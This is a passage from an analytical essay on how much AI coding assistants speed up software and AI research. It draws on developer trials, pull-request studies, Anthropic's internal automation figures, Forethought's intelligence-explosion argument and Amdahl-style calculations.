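| Shared checkpoints | Running, and some coding | Saves most of the pretraining | Many, for work on existing models | Improves with each released model | Everyone, for open-weight models |
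| AI coding assistance | Coding and debugging, and increasingly running and analysis | Consumes it | Probably many | Improves within months | Mostly paying users, with the newest models reaching their developers first |

Of the five tooling shifts, only AI coding assistance itself uses a lot of computation. At one software company, spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. An AI company can't run experiments on a chip while that chip is running a coding agent.

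The evidence on newcomers is indirect. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three field experiments in which companies gave an AI assistant to a random selection of their developers. Less experienced developers adopted the assistant more often and gained more from it. This suggests AI assistance could help people enter research, as the Kinect did, but these developers already had programming jobs.

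### Karpathy on AI as an extension of computing

Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt the 1989 network, is a prominent advocate of treating AI as one more programming tool. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 podcast interview, Patel suggested to him that compilers and better languages had made programmers more productive without causing an explosion. Karpathy answered that he saw a "continuum" that began with code editors and type checking and now includes AI agents. Compilers took over writing machine instructions, and he thinks AI is gradually taking over more of the low-level work.

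The full transcript gives the forecast less support than that answer suggests. Patel asked whether a million copies of Karpathy would cause an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid and accelerating AI progress. Karpathy said yes, but called it "business as usual", because automation has been speeding itself up for centuries. The steady trend he predicted was in economic growth, which he expects to stay at about 2% a year. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in economic output figures and could not find it. As with algorithmic progress, nobody knows what the trend would have been without them.

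Karpathy also had first-hand evidence from writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small chatbot. He had just spent a little over a month on it and had found coding agents "not net useful". He had written his own routine for combining gradients from eight GPUs, and the agents kept trying to replace it with PyTorch's standard one. They did help with a routine report and with a component that he rewrote in Rust, a language he knew less well. He thought agents were poor at writing code unlike anything that already existed, which AI research needs, and gave this as a reason for expecting slower progress than others did.

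That experience was soon out of date. In February 2026, Karpathy stressed that coding agents had improved suddenly, writing that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a remark reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. By March, five months after agents had been little help with nanochat, he had built autoresearch, a system in which an agent runs hundreds of experiments, largely on its own, to find better ways of training the same program.

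Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, a program for web templates that hundreds of people had worked on over 20 years. After around 120 automated experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on a benchmark. Lütke had 974 tests to catch broken changes and a clear number to improve. Researchers have similar conditions when they train a small network to a fixed loss, but not when they choose which question to study.

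Karpathy's two remarks are compatible, because a tool can improve suddenly and still need people to set its goals. But the later remark removes much of the reason he gave in October for expecting agents to contribute little to AI research.

### A tool or a worker?

The case for calling AI coding assistance another tool is that people still choose the question and decide whether to trust the answer, as they do with a compiler. Much of the difficulty AI removes is accidental, meaning it comes from the programming tools rather than the problem itself.

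Anthropic's own figures partly support this. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reported the 26 percent figure in September. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it entirely without people.

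The same figures can support the opposite view, since the share that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February to 26% six months later. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the rise is too large to dismiss as rating error alone.

People who think AI differs from earlier tools point to the range of work it can do. A better compiler still only compiles code, while AI assistants, which started with coding, now run experiments and sometimes suggest the next one. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small network. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

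In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models what they would do next. A Claude judge that could see how the work turned out preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision. The results therefore don't show that the models have better judgement than researchers.

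Anthropic also gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

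Patel told Karpathy that an AI able to replace a person completely would differ from earlier technologies because it would be "labor itself". He said this did not apply to the coding assistants of the time, which he considered closer to compilers than to replacement workers. The two therefore disagreed less about those assistants than about what would happen if AI could replace researchers completely.

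### If AI did all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the most detailed case that full automation would differ from any earlier tool. Training a leading model takes far more computation than running one copy. Forethought estimates that the chips used for training could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a top researcher, AI would supply far more research labour than people do now.

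Forethought estimates that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that so much extra labour could cut this to one or two months. Progress would then keep accelerating only if this feedback outpaced the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

Amdahl's law shows why the last few percent of the work matter. If AI does 95% of a project's work a thousand times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the project goes about 20 times faster. At 99% it goes about 91 times faster, and at 100% it goes 1,000 times faster. The formula has no sharp boundary between a tool and a replacement, but experience with tools that sped up a third of the work is a very poor guide to what happens when AI does nearly all of it.

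Forethought considers several obstacles. The first capable systems might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Experiments also need chips, and training each new model might take months. Forethought replies that with better algorithms, both experiments and training would need less compute. That would help, but human researchers already use such gains to run larger experiments, and AI systems doing research might have to do the same. If experiments took 20% of a project's time and could not be sped up, the project would go only five times faster even if all the other work were instant.

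The four earlier tools provide no test of this argument, because people still did most of the research with them. The forecast from past tools applies to AI coding assistance only as long as people remain necessary to the research.

### Trials with individual developers

Early AI assistants, which suggested code as people typed, brought a modest gain. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* found that, across three field experiments, developers who used such an assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could be from about 6% to 46%.

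METR's first trial found instead that AI slowed developers down. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time per task with AI, and the new recruits needed 4% less, but both results could be due to chance.

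METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from working without their usual tools.

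*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the same data to examine which tasks AI sped up most. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If the missing tasks had similar speedups, including them would raise the average only a little. But their speedups may have been larger. One participant admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

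### From more code to more results

More recent studies follow people at work over longer periods. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technical chief told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main version.

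Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change over the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the April 2026 level of use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though they argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

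Developers do not seem to have inflated the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The effect grew with practice, from about 1.5-fold after three months to twofold after nine. A study that measures only the first few weeks with a new tool could therefore miss much of its benefit.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. Research code is often new and short-lived, so it may benefit more than ordinary business software. However, he and his colleagues warn that the company was unusually favourable to AI and put no limits on its use, so they treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

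Human reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold in total while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers made up for much of this decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed.

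In open-source AI research, the decline in review is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 repositories from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests, so at least that share involved AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with them. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it.

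*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how much of the extra code became finished software. The study matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows activity after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

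| Measure | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain is smaller for measures further from writing code. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers concluded that the benefit depends largely on whether AI also speeds up the later stages.

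Releases are still a poor proxy for research findings. A developer can put more work into each release, so 1.3 could understate the gain. The study also has little direct data on software quality and does not cover programs that companies build for their own use.

### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies report much larger gains than most of these studies do. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was a fourfold gain. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, and participants in the first METR trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed.

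Some of the extra work also would not have happened without AI. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Counting the fixes as four years of saved labour exaggerates the benefit, because Anthropic might never have assigned anyone to the task.

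The newest evidence is an outside review by METR, which found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had access to internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. If the finding is right, progress at one leading company accelerated while AI coding assistance was spreading. No study has shown a similar acceleration during the spread of frameworks.

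The report does not give the share of the doubling that was due to AI. Staff and computation at leading companies have also been growing quickly. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Before publication, Anthropic removed details of what was driving the speedup, so outsiders cannot check the explanation.

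### A worked calibration

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 35 of them spent coding, and AI makes coding three times faster. Coding then takes about 12 days and everything else still takes 65, so the whole project takes about 77 days, which is about 1.3 times faster.

The 35% comes from ordinary software development. Dubach (2026), a blog post on AI and programming, puts writing code at 25–35% of the work. The share in machine learning may be higher, since the researchers Owen interviewed spent most of their time coding and debugging. The table gives the research speedup for other shares.

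| Coding share | Coding 3 times faster | Coding 10 times faster | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 35% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The figures from Demirer and colleagues fit this simple model fairly well. If commits measure coding speed and releases measure finished projects, a 2.8-fold gain in commits and a 1.3-fold gain in releases imply a coding share of 36%. Measuring coding speed by lines of code instead gives 24%. The close match is partly luck, because neither measure corresponds exactly to a term in the formula.

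The formula also assumes that extra code cannot replace other work. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic assumed that it partly can, which would raise the speedup here from 1.3 to about 1.5. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output is a much poorer substitute for human effort than Kwa assumed, which would put the speedup at about 1.34.

Several precedents suggest a figure below 1.3. With the Kinect, established researchers published only 9% more papers. They may have spent some of the time they saved on other things, and AI users may do the same. New tools also tend to create new chores. If checking AI-written code took an extra 10 days, the example project would take about 87 days and the speedup would fall to 1.15.

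Graphics processors are another reason for caution, because they showed how much progress can depend on computation. In this example, Kwa's weighting of labour against computation would reduce 1.3 to about 1.2.

Other precedents point to a higher figure. Frameworks helped people with fast computers far more. Suppose 35 of the 65 other days are spent waiting for runs, and new chips cut those 35 days to 3.5. The project would take 68.5 days without AI and about 45 with it, so AI would speed it up by a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.3. This larger speedup depends on researchers keeping their experiments the same size, which most users of graphics processors did not do.

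The Kinect study also found that newcomers probably added more to the field than established researchers did by working faster. If AI made each established researcher 1.3 times as productive and newcomers contributed another 30% of the field's old output, the field would produce 1.6 times as much as before, so its growth would overstate the speedup for each established researcher.

High-level programming languages are the precedent most likely to raise the figure, because they shortened more than one stage of the work by preventing mistakes as well as saving typing. AI assistance could do the same by helping to debug code, set up runs and analyse results. If it made another 30 days of the example project three times faster, the project's speedup would rise from 1.3 to 1.8. Making coding alone ten times faster would raise it only to 1.5. With a coding share of 35%, even instant coding could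 not explain a doubling like the one METR found at Anthropic. Other causes must have contributed, such as AI help with other stages, more staff or more computation.
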